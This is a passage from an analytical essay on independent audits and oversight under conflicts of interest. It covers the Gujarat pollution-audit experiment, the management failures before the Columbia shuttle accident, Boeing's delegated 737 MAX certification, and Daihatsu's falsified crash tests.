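About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers sent teams to measure pollution at plants in both groups, so this result does not rely on the auditors' reports. On average across all pollutants, plants in the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, a statistically significant difference. The clearest example is biochemical oxygen demand, which measures organic waste by the oxygen that microbes use to break it down. It averaged about 300 milligrams per litre of wastewater in the ordinary system and half that in the new one. The plants discharged as much wastewater as before, so they had not diluted it.

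The evidence that air pollution fell is weaker. Water pollutants fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but air pollutants together fell by only 0.05, which could easily be chance, so the fall in particulates is less certain than the halving of organic waste. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and a plant at five times the limit would still exceed it after halving its pollution.

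The teams surveyed 89% of plants in the new system and 84% in the ordinary one, and most of the plants they missed had closed. Counting the closed plants as emitting nothing would somewhat narrow the gap between the groups. In a typical year, about three in ten plants in each group also failed to submit an audit report, and most were not punished, so the new system did not reach every plant assigned to it.

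Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit cost about $400 more per plant per year and that backchecks added another $180. They valued the fall in pollution at $7,275 per plant, using the charges that China and Colombia levied on the same pollutants. More than 60% of that value came from particulates, where the evidence is less certain. They call both the cost and benefit estimates tentative and say they cannot rule out a net benefit of zero.

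### Twice as many inspections

The second arm of the experiment tested more frequent inspections. The researchers hired recently retired Board staff to help inspect a random half of a larger sample of 961 plants. They aimed to raise inspections from about two a year to four, but plants in this group averaged 3.14 a year, compared with 1.39 for the others.

The inspectors found more violations. The Board issued 0.35 citations per plant in the group with extra inspections, compared with 0.15 in the other group, and sent the first group nearly twice as many warnings of closure. But it did not order significantly more closures or cut off water or electricity to significantly more plants. Pollution was 0.10 standard deviations lower in the group with extra inspections, which was not a statistically significant difference.

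The results are too imprecise to conclude that independent checks work and frequent ones do not. The 95% confidence interval for the extra inspections runs from a fall of about 0.26 standard deviations to a rise of 0.06, so it includes the 0.21 fall under the new audit system. Duflo and colleagues regarded the inspection results as preliminary in 2013, and their explanation was that a citation is still several steps away from a serious penalty.

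Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues later gave another reason in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They found that the Board aimed its ordinary inspections at the plants it expected to be dirtiest, whereas the experiment sent the extra inspectors to plants at random. Half of all plants had fewer than one inspection a year, while the worst might have ten. In simulations with the researchers' model, inspections chosen by the Board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Even so, the Board had poor information about which plants polluted.

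Random assignment improved the audits because plants could no longer choose their own auditors, which they had done to find lenient ones. The extra inspections in the second arm did not add independence, and assigning them at random made them less useful because the regulator, which knew something about where to look, could no longer choose which plants to visit.

The new audit system also gave the Board believable readings from plants across the sample, including some very dirty ones. That could explain why those plants cut their pollution even though the Board had seldom acted on audits before. The researchers' explanation assumes that plant managers expected penalties once the reports became accurate, but the experiment did not measure those expectations.

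### Which part of the package worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so the results cannot show what each would have achieved alone. The fee also rose to nearly twice the average that plants in the ordinary system reported paying. In the formula for audit quality, the higher fee could have raised P(find), because auditors could afford to take the readings, while random assignment and backchecks raised P(report). Paying auditors more while still letting plants choose them might have improved the audits somewhat, or might only have made false reports more profitable.

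The auditors in the new system had also volunteered for it. More audit firms applied than the researchers needed, probably because the pay was good, and honest firms had the most to gain from a system that covered the cost of honest work. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from attracting better auditors. A regulator would welcome that, but could not expect the same result if it forced every existing auditor into the scheme.

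Evidence from New York is relevant to one part of the package, the fixed fee. Most American states that test cars for emissions use private garages, and drivers choose which one to visit. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 New York facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Bennett and colleagues argue that the problem is especially serious where garages cannot compete freely on price, because an easy pass is then one of the few ways left to attract customers.

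This was not an experiment, and nobody retested the cars. Pass rates can differ between garages because the cars differ, so they are a less direct sign of leniency than the backchecks in Gujarat. Still, the pattern suggests that regulating the price of a check does little to keep inspectors honest when customers can take their next job elsewhere. It also shows that the problem is not confined to countries with weak regulators.

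### The scheme after the experiment

The researchers had raised the money in the central pool, and a permanent scheme could not rely on such funding. They proposed that the Board instead charge the plants, as it already did for its own sampling, and treat failure to pay as an offence. They thought the Board could assign auditors with an ordinary spreadsheet.

According to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie, 2019), which helped to fund the experiment, the Board's leaders approved a revised scheme in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015. The scheme provided for random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts, much like the first year of the experiment. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, also describes the 2015 guidelines as a result of their work. Both organisations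 have an interest in presenting the research as influential.

*Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat by India's national auditor, the CAG, examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found problems with how the scheme ran. By then the Board was assigning the auditors every year, but their chimney readings did not match those in the Board's own inspection reports or from the continuous monitors at some plants. Only six of the reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those contained errors. The Board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and it did not publish the reports.

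The review is a poor test of whether the reform reduced false reports at plants like those in the experiment. A mismatch does not by itself show which reading was wrong. The 26 plants also included power stations, refineries and cement works, whereas the experiment had covered small and medium-sized plants, mostly in textiles. Duflo and colleagues had expected false reporting to be less of a problem at the larger plants, which engineering colleges and similar institutions audit.

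The Board had little capacity to supervise anyone. In February 2018 the state abolished 223 of its 728 posts. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of industrial permits the Board had granted under the main pollution laws rose from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it collected each year rose only from 19,567 to 24,542. Annual samples per permit therefore fell from about 2.1 to 0.8.

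## The space shuttle Columbia: safety staff funded by the programme they checked

At NASA, the US space agency, the space shuttle's safety staff worked for the agency or its contractors, and the shuttle programme paid for their work. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and its seven astronauts died. The physical cause, according to *Report Volume I* (2003) of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, was a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure.

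In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of its report on NASA's history and management, the Board argued that the agency's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

### A fixed date for a piece of the space station

In 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and the White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation. To save money, a task force proposed limiting the shuttle to four flights a year. Planners calculated that at this rate NASA could launch a section of the station called Node 2 by 19 February 2004. Node 2 would complete the core of the American part, and NASA had to show it could deliver this core on time and within budget before it could build anything more.

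The Board accepted that the date was realistic when NASA first approved it. But by late summer 2002, technical faults and other delays had used up most of the slack, and NASA needed to prepare and launch ten flights in under 16 months to meet the date.

The number of spare days left before the Node 2 launch became one of the main measures of both the shuttle and station programmes. Their managers briefed NASA's administrator every month, and the spare days typically took up more than half of the slides. Staff gained days by working through holidays, doing more tasks in parallel and cutting some tests. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver with a clock counting down to 19 February 2004. Employees found it funny because they thought NASA would miss the date, but it made clear to them what headquarters wanted. In December 2002, the programme managers put the most probable launch between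 19 March and 19 April 2004, but they kept the February target.

### How a foam strike became a repair job

In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket on another shuttle flight. NASA had classed every earlier foam loss it knew of from that area as an in-flight anomaly, its category for serious problems. This time, managers recorded a less serious "action" and let the tank's engineers report back after the next launch. At the review before that launch, managers accepted with little question that the foam did not threaten the flight's safety. The engineers' deadline later slipped until after Columbia's launch.

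That decision made it awkward to treat Columbia's foam strike as dangerous. If the strike was dangerous, the reasoning behind the previous flight had been wrong, and the next shuttle, due to launch in about a month, would have to wait. That could delay Node 2. If the foam had only damaged some heat-resistant tiles, technicians could replace them between flights.

Linda Ham chaired the team that managed Columbia's mission and also had a senior role in preparing the next launch. On 21 January, five days after Columbia's launch, she wrote to her superior that the earlier reasoning "was lousy then and still is". The Board found that most of her questions about the foam concerned the next flight rather than the one in orbit.

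### Who paid the safety staff, and who could overrule them

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, called NASA's safety system "silent" and recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director.

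The shuttle programme paid for the safety work that was meant to check it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003 the programme decided for itself how much safety and engineering oversight it needed. The programme had also lost more than 40% of its budget and workforce in a decade, and NASA had cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half. Safety staff had no power to halt a flight, so managers responsible for the schedule could overrule their objections. A task force had warned NASA about this in 2002 and proposed that an independent safety organisation hold one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

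Safety representatives attended the meetings about Columbia's foam strike, but the Board described them as passive. On 22 January, Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, spoke to a safety manager in Houston and to Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, about getting pictures of the wing. The Houston manager said he had heard that the strike was within past experience, and O'Connor left the matter to the shuttle's managers. O'Connor worked for headquarters, not the programme, so a separate budget would probably not have been enough to make the safety staff speak up. They also needed their own analysis of the damage and the authority to act on it.

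### Three requests for a picture

Photo analysts noticed the strike on 17 January, the day after launch. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its climb, and none of their cameras had a clear view of the impact. The group's head asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to find out whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit. That afternoon, before any analysis had started, senior managers said that the strike posed no safety problem and that nobody needed to work on it over the holiday weekend.

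Boeing engineers estimated the damage anyway, using a program called Crater that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's tiles. Engineers had tested Crater only on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The team discounted this because Crater had overstated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. They also judged, with less analysis, that the foam could not break the panels on the wing's front edge, where it had made the hole.

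The team knew that its answer depended on where the foam had hit, and on 21 January every member supported asking for pictures. A contractor's manager had already suggested this by telephone to another shuttle manager, Lambert Austin. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, emailed its formal request to his own superiors in the engineering department rather than to the managers running the mission. The shuttle's managers came to believe that engineers would like the pictures but that the flight did not need them.

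Hale and Austin contacted the military, which began looking for a suitable camera. On the morning of 22 January, Ham asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. They all said no, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham didn't ask the team analysing the damage. She was also concerned that turning Columbia to face a camera would interrupt the crew's experiments.

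The team took the cancellation as a final answer to its own request. A manager told Rocha's co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", a phrase most of the team could not define when the Board asked. Rocha wrote an email saying the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

On 24 January the team presented its results to a room so full that engineers stood in the hallway. Its analysis had not shown a danger to the flight, but the team stressed how uncertain the analysis was. An hour later, a manager summarised the work for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but nobody asked a technical question, and Ham confirmed with him that the damage was "a turnaround issue only". The official minutes left out the foam strike. On 29 January, the head of space flight agreed to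 accept an offer of military pictures if taking them did not interfere with other work, but nobody took any.

### Who has to prove what

Before a launch, engineers should have to show that a shuttle is safe to fly. During Columbia's flight, managers expected the worried engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, and denied them the images they needed to do so. The Rogers Commission had found that NASA made the same reversal before the Challenger launch, when it required a contractor to prove that the shuttle was not safe to fly.

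The choice between these rules matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose engineers think there is a 2% chance that the wing has a dangerous hole. If they have to prove danger, 2% is far too little and the flight continues as planned. If managers have to show that the shuttle is safe, 2% is far too much and they must investigate. A rough way to value the picture avoids the need for either side to prove anything first:

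chance that a picture saves the crew = chance of dangerous damage × chance of a rescue if NASA knows about it

With a 2% chance of damage and a 25% chance of rescue, taking the picture would save seven lives in one case out of 200, which justifies losing a few hours of experiments. But if rescue is impossible, the picture cannot help the crew. Ham and the tile expert managers consulted both said that nothing could be done about serious damage, although nobody had studied the question.

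After the accident, the Board asked NASA to study whether a rescue had been possible. NASA concluded that it could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests, and that Columbia's crew could have survived in orbit until 15 February. The plan needed a flawless launch and would have exposed a second crew to the same risk from foam. NASA would also have had to confirm the damage before 22 January, the day it cancelled the request for pictures.

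### What the Board could document

NASA's managers could reply that the Board saw schedule pressure in ordinary decisions because it knew how the flight had ended. In *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, Cowing (2003) reports that the Board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, said every manager had denied that there was schedule pressure, while every worker had reported a lot of it. The workers also knew the outcome, since they gave these accounts after seven people had died. Some people spoke to the Board off the record, so outsiders cannot check everything it heard.

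However, the screensaver, the slides on spare days and Ham's emails about the next flight all date from before the accident, so the evidence of pressure does not rest on memory alone. The slides also show what NASA gave up to gain time, including some structural inspections and part of the testing at its launch site.

The Board could not document that the deadline changed any decision about Columbia's foam. Its formal finding is only that the countdown to it "may have begun to influence" managers, including in their treatment of the October strike. Managers might have refused the pictures even without a deadline, because shuttles had been surviving foam strikes for 22 years and an expert they trusted told them that the strike on Columbia would only mean replacing some tiles. The October strike was classed as less serious when the schedule had almost no slack left, which fits the Board's suspicion.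 But one decision is not enough to separate the effect of the deadline from that of growing familiarity with foam.

### The remedies and what NASA did with them

The Board made 29 recommendations, of which NASA had to carry out 15 before the shuttle flew again. The main organisational one was an independent technical authority, a group of engineers outside the shuttle programme who would be responsible for its technical requirements. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, only this group could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. It would also decide what counts as an anomaly and verify independently that each shuttle was ready for launch. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a Board member, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under the proposed system, the managers who needed the next launch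 could not have downgraded the October foam strike themselves.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA headquarters directly fund an independent technical authority. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over everyone who worked on shuttle safety. It recommended a flight schedule that matched the available resources, with regular reviews of the risk that each deadline added. Seventeen years earlier, the Rogers Commission had also asked for a flight rate consistent with NASA's resources.

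NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which it described as providing independent tests, analysis and reviews across the agency (NASA, 2004). An internal NASA review of the Board's findings accepted, in the chapter *Organizational Structure*, that safety and engineering organisations throughout the agency lacked authority and independence. NASA first gave the new technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists known as warrant holders. After Michael Griffin became administrator in 2005, NASA redesigned the system and moved much of the authority to engineers and safety staff at its field centres. These staff could still take a dispute up a chain of command separate from the programme's, but the redesign returned power to the centres, where the old safety organisations had been weak.

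NASA only had to produce a plan for the organisational changes before the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005. In observations published on SpaceRef before that launch, reviewers wrote that NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 recommendations tied to it and had missed chances to correct long-standing faults in the organisation's behaviour. The reviewers acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight.

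On the July 2005 flight, a piece of foam from the tank narrowly missed the right wing of the shuttle Discovery. The following year, *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* described renewed pressure to fly, this time to finish the space station by 2010. NASA had again delivered a modified tank to the launch site before completing safety tests on it.

At the June 2006 review before Discovery's next launch, O'Connor and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against flying until NASA had redesigned more of the tank's foam. Griffin, the head of the agency, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station, and Discovery flew in July and returned safely. In 2003, O'Connor had let the shuttle's managers decide whether to get pictures of Columbia. In 2006 he put his objection on record and Griffin had to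 answer it, but neither O'Connor nor Scolese could stop the launch.

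## Boeing and Daihatsu: employees who certify their own company's products

The shuttle's safety staff had no outside regulator to turn to, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aircraft makers. The FAA lets some of the makers' own employees approve aircraft on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. AI developers also have employees who review models before launch, but those reviewers do not act for a regulator.

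An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified the design. Certification consists of many findings that a part or system meets a particular rule. FAA specialists make some of these findings. For others, Boeing's engineers run a test or analysis, and another Boeing employee, called an authorized representative, examines the result and approves it on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays the representative, who may also advise the company as a technical expert.

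The FAA once appointed such engineers individually and dealt with them directly. Since 2009, Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA authorises the company as a whole and Boeing runs the unit the representatives belong to. The authorisation covers new designs, changes to existing ones, production and major repairs. A Boeing vice-president was the unit's lead administrator while the company was developing the 737 MAX.

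Delegation should raise P(find) in the audit quality formula, because representatives know the aircraft and can easily reach its designers. But it may lower P(report), because a representative who withholds an approval delays the company that pays them.

### Clocks, stock and a training target

Boeing launched the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, and the FAA certified it on 8 March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure then spent 18 months investigating the aircraft. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), is one party's account, but it draws heavily on Boeing's emails and documents and on interviews with its managers.

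Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, put countdown clocks in the conference room where its most senior managers met. The clocks counted down to the day workers would first switch on the aircraft's power and to its first flight. Leverkuhn called them "an excitement generator", but he also described a mantra about "the value of a day". Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, recalled that the clock dated from 2012 and was there to keep everyone on schedule. NASA had a screensaver that served much the same purpose before the loss of Columbia.

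When the MAX first flew in January 2016, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options in appreciation of his work. A first flight shows that an aircraft can take off and land, but its design may still change. Over the next few months, Boeing gave more authority to MCAS, the flight-control software that played a central part in both crashes. Teal approved the design of MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor.

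Boeing also had a target of letting pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. In 2013, one of its technical pilots warned that adding synthetic airspeed, a backup that estimates an aircraft's speed from other data, would probably put that target at risk. The backup can also help reveal a fault in the kind of sensor that MCAS used. According to an engineer's internal complaint, managers rejected it because of its cost and its possible effect on training. In September 2016, a month after the FAA provisionally agreed that pilots did not need the simulator, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to develop the shorter training.

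The clocks and awards show what managers watched and rewarded at Boeing, where the representatives also worked, but neither was specifically for the representatives. A survey provides better evidence of pressure on them.

### The 2016 survey of representatives

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed members of its ODA unit about undue pressure. More than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced it, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. In their comments, they mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule, and confusion between their role for the FAA and their role as Boeing's experts.

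Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee in October 2019 that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, said the company trained managers in how to treat representatives and that the FAA had audited its response and agreed with it. This does not answer the concern about the 39%, because someone can know how to report pressure and still expect a complaint to damage their career.

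The committee got the survey from a whistleblower. Boeing had run it for its own use before either crash, so the respondents were not defending themselves after an accident. But the figures do not separate representatives who worked on the MAX from those who worked on other aircraft. They also do not show how often pressure changed a decision, because a representative who resisted pressure counts the same as one who gave in.

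### A reaction slower than ten seconds

MCAS was meant to push the aircraft's nose down when it pointed too high relative to the oncoming air. The MAX had a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots worked out how to disable it. It did so more than 20 times on the flight that crashed in Indonesia and four times on the one that crashed in Ethiopia.

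Boeing had tested a failure of this kind in a flight simulator by November 2012, when an engineer described two results in an email. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the condition "catastrophic", a term the FAA uses for failures likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

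The engineer asked colleagues how severely to rate the failure. They could rate it hazardous if they assumed that trained pilots would react quickly enough, or catastrophic, a more severe grade, if they assumed that some would not. The rating mattered because FAA guidance says that the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophe. Boeing did not rate the failure severe enough to require a backup such as a second sensor.

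Between July 2015 and June 2018, Boeing repeated the simulator result in six internal documents on the requirements for MCAS. According to these documents, pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, but a reaction slower than ten seconds was catastrophic because the crew could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. Boeing issued four of the six documents before the FAA certified the MAX.

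At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of these documents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the ten-second result, and Boeing found no record of sending the documents to the agency. Teal, the chief project engineer, said he first learned of the result while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020.

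Representatives did raise concerns inside Boeing. In December 2015, one of them asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS kept counteracting the pilot, the same person recommended that Boeing examine the problem through its formal process for tracking faults. Another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down at once, which both crashes later showed to be wrong.

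At a review meeting on 22 June 2016, participants considered the possibility that a faulty sensor would set off MCAS. They concluded that MCAS had only a small effect compared with the aircraft's other systems and did not need a redesign, and they decided against further flight tests. The representative had identified a fatal weakness 15 months before certification, but other Boeing employees answered the question without the FAA hearing about it.

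### Why the silence does not prove pressure

A representative could have kept quiet about the ten-second result even if no manager had influenced them. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would deal with a runaway stabiliser, a similar failure, within about four seconds, and Boeing assumed the same for MCAS. Anyone who accepted that assumption would have seen a ten-second reaction as an exceptional case that the design did not have to cover.

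The assumption about reaction times was poor. An international group of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer to react. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the many alarms that a faulty sensor could set off at the same time as MCAS. But the FAA had made the same assumption, so a representative could have made it without being dishonest or afraid.

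Boeing also held that federal rules did not require it to share the data. FAA staff who reviewed MCAS after the first crash seem to have read the rules similarly. In a February 2019 draft report, which the agency never finished, they found gaps in what Boeing had told the FAA but no breach of FAA regulations. A representative who believed the company had no duty to pass on the result might have believed that they had no such duty either.

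There is also little evidence about each person. Someone who received a copy of a technical document may not have read its paragraph about slow reactions, or may have assumed that a colleague responsible for MCAS would deal with it. A conversation with an FAA engineer might have left no record.

If each of the four representatives had an even chance of telling the FAA and decided independently, all four would have stayed silent only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Their silence therefore suggests that they had a reason in common. They may have feared delaying the MAX, or they may have shared a belief that the result did not matter or that the FAA did not need it.

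The committee concluded that Boeing explained the test away and chose not to inform the FAA. Its account of the test does not quote any manager telling a representative to withhold the result, or include an explanation from the four representatives. The survey makes pressure a plausible cause, but only the representatives' testimony or a message from the time could show whether it was the cause in this case.

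According to the transport department's inspector general, Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not examine it closely. When Boeing later expanded what MCAS could do, it did not update some of the certification plans to describe the change. The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the first crash.

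### The case for delegation

The December 2015 email is evidence for delegation as well as against it. A Boeing employee knew enough about MCAS to see its main weakness while the FAA's specialists were paying the system little attention. An outside inspector might have needed months to find the same weakness and would still have depended on Boeing for the documents. Random assignment of auditors, which improved pollution audits in Gujarat, would be hard to copy here because few people outside a manufacturer know its flight-control software well enough to check it.

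The other main argument is cost. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. He was defending his agency's system, so the figures may be high. But even far fewer specialists would be hard to recruit, since Boeing and its rivals want the same people. Delegating routine approvals also leaves FAA staff more time for new or dangerous features, as long as the company tells them which features those are.

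In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the transport secretary judged delegation an appropriate and effective tool, but it noted that nobody had required or presented an overall assessment of the MAX's risks. Supporters of delegation can also point out that flying became much safer in the two decades before the crashes, while the FAA was delegating work to manufacturers. As with company accounts, though, a good record is only weak evidence that the checks work.

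These arguments would all hold even if a representative's pay and promotion did not depend on managers who want the aircraft approved. Most of the reforms after the crashes were meant to keep the expertise while reducing that dependence.

### The reforms and the panel of 2024

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS did. The FAA must approve each representative individually, and the Act bans interference with representatives' work for the agency. Boeing reorganised the management of its ODA unit in 2021 and appointed an ombudsperson in 2022 to hear representatives' concerns.

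The Act also required an independent review, which began in March 2023. The reviewers held more than 250 interviews, visited six Boeing sites and read seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, contains their 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel judged that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for managers to interfere with representatives or retaliate against them, and that Boeing was effectively communicating the representatives' independence. But some opportunities remained, particularly through salaries and the furlough rankings that help determine whom the company lays off first. The panel thought this affected how well representatives could do their work for the FAA.

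A manager who influences these rankings can put pressure on representatives without giving an improper order. If representatives believe that delaying a programme lowers their ranking, they have a reason to approve the next item quickly. An ombudsperson can investigate a threat, but would find it much harder to connect a slightly smaller pay rise a year later to a particular decision. Some of the panel's interviewees, including representatives, doubted that Boeing's systems for reporting safety concerns would protect them from retaliation.

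The panel also found that employees at all levels knew little about Boeing's safety measures and had trouble telling them apart. It found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture, and procedures for managing safety that confused employees because they were complex and kept changing. A delivery target is much easier to understand, so employees may follow it in daily decisions even where company policy puts safety first.

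These findings are expert opinion based on many interviews. They describe how Boeing could still punish a representative, not how many it had punished. The panel had no mandate to investigate particular accidents, but it wrote that serious quality problems at Boeing that became public during its work had increased its concerns.

### Speed and quality in the factory

Certification includes both approving a design and confirming that each aircraft matches it. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted staff under schedule pressure were bypassing established processes. With 38 unfinished aircraft outside the factory, he recommended stopping the production line until workers had caught up.

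Scott Campbell, the head of the programme, replied that quality came before the schedule. When the two met in July, Pierson said that the military would stop work in such conditions, and by his account Campbell answered that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Boeing kept increasing production, from 47 aircraft a month to 52. The House committee found no evidence that the problems Pierson described contributed to either crash.

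In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of a MAX in flight. The FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month and sent about 35 people to audit Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems for six weeks. It gave Boeing about 48 hours' notice, compared with one or two weeks for a routine audit. The FAA alleged 97 breaches by Boeing and 21 by Spirit.

That September, Democratic majority staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published details of the audit and of an internal Boeing survey from May in *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). About 2,100 people in manufacturing took part in the survey, and only 47% of respondents reacted favourably to the statement that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. Some of the other 53% may have given a neutral answer rather than saying that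 standards had fallen. But Boeing concluded that schedule pressure was "still significant", at a time when the FAA was holding production well below the rate of 2018.

The 47% is not comparable with the 39% from 2016. In the earlier survey, representatives reported whether they had experienced undue pressure, while in the later one, factory staff and their managers answered questions about their teams' standards. The two groups do different work, and neither survey shows whether pressure on representatives has fallen since the reforms.

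The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also found that Boeing allowed some employees in the Seattle area and Salt Lake City to inspect the quality of parts and sub-assemblies they had made themselves. FAA officials acknowledged that this appeared to be an inherent conflict of interest. Such an inspection is not an audit, even though a worker may be quite capable of spotting their own mistakes.

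### Delegation to Boeing in 2025 and 2026

After the crashes, the FAA took back from Boeing the task of issuing the airworthiness certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. But Boeing kept its ODA, which the FAA renewed in 2025 for three years.

In September 2025, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would give its inspectors more time to watch aircraft being built. That could make them more likely to find faults, because a fault inside a wing is easier to see before workers close the wing up. The following month, the FAA raised the limit on MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 42.

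The alternating weeks could also provide a rough test of independence. Aircraft finished in one week should be much like those finished in the next, so if Boeing's representatives consistently found fewer faults than the FAA's inspectors over many months, it would suggest that the representatives were more lenient or less thorough. This test would be weaker than the backchecks in Gujarat, because no aircraft would be inspected twice and Boeing might schedule difficult aircraft for its own weeks.

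### Falsified tests at Daihatsu

Japan's authorities certify new car models themselves, but they rely partly on tests that the manufacturer runs and reports. The employees who ran these tests at Daihatsu, a Japanese small-car maker owned by Toyota, therefore did not act for the regulator, as employees do under the FAA's delegation. The regulator's decision still depended on whether they told the truth.

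In April and May 2023, Daihatsu disclosed irregularities in side-collision tests and commissioned an outside committee, chaired by Makoto Kaiami, to investigate. The committee reported on 20 December. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), issued the same day, lists 174 further irregularities in 25 categories of test. In all, the irregularities affected 64 models and three engines, including 22 models and one engine that Toyota sold under its own name. Daihatsu stopped shipping every model it was producing, in Japan and abroad.

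One of the irregularities concerned the airbag control unit, a small computer that uses crash sensor readings to determine when to fire the airbag. For tests on several models, including the Daihatsu Move and the Toyota Town Ace, Daihatsu used a different unit from the one in the cars it sold. A successful test could therefore show that the airbag protects a passenger if it fires at the right moment, but not that the production unit would fire it then.

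Later checks found that the airbags did meet the standard for protecting occupants. But they also suggested that one model, sold as the Daihatsu Cast and the Toyota Pixis Joy, might not meet the rule that doors must unlock after a side collision so that people can get out or rescuers can reach them. Toyota knew of no accidents connected with the problem.

For the other irregularities, Daihatsu repeated tests or verified the results by technical analysis, and found that the cars met the legal standards. TÜV Rheinland Japan, an outside testing organisation, confirmed that this work was valid. Most of the cars were therefore probably as safe as the law required. This makes it less likely that Daihatsu's staff were mainly hiding defects they knew about, and their dishonesty may more often have saved time.

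### A schedule with no room for a second attempt

The Kaiami committee blamed an overly tight and rigid development schedule. Staff felt they had to pass crash tests on the first attempt, because a failure would mean preparing another car, repeating the test and perhaps changing the design, while the launch date stayed the same.

A schedule that leaves no time for repeat tests is hard to keep honestly. Suppose a new model has to pass 25 tests and has a 98% chance of passing each one at the first attempt, independently of the others. The chance of passing all 25 without a repeat is 0.98^25, or about 60%. If the chance of passing each test is 90%, the chance of passing them all falls to about 7%. A company that schedules every model this way will regularly have to choose between launching late and falsifying a result, even if its cars are well designed.

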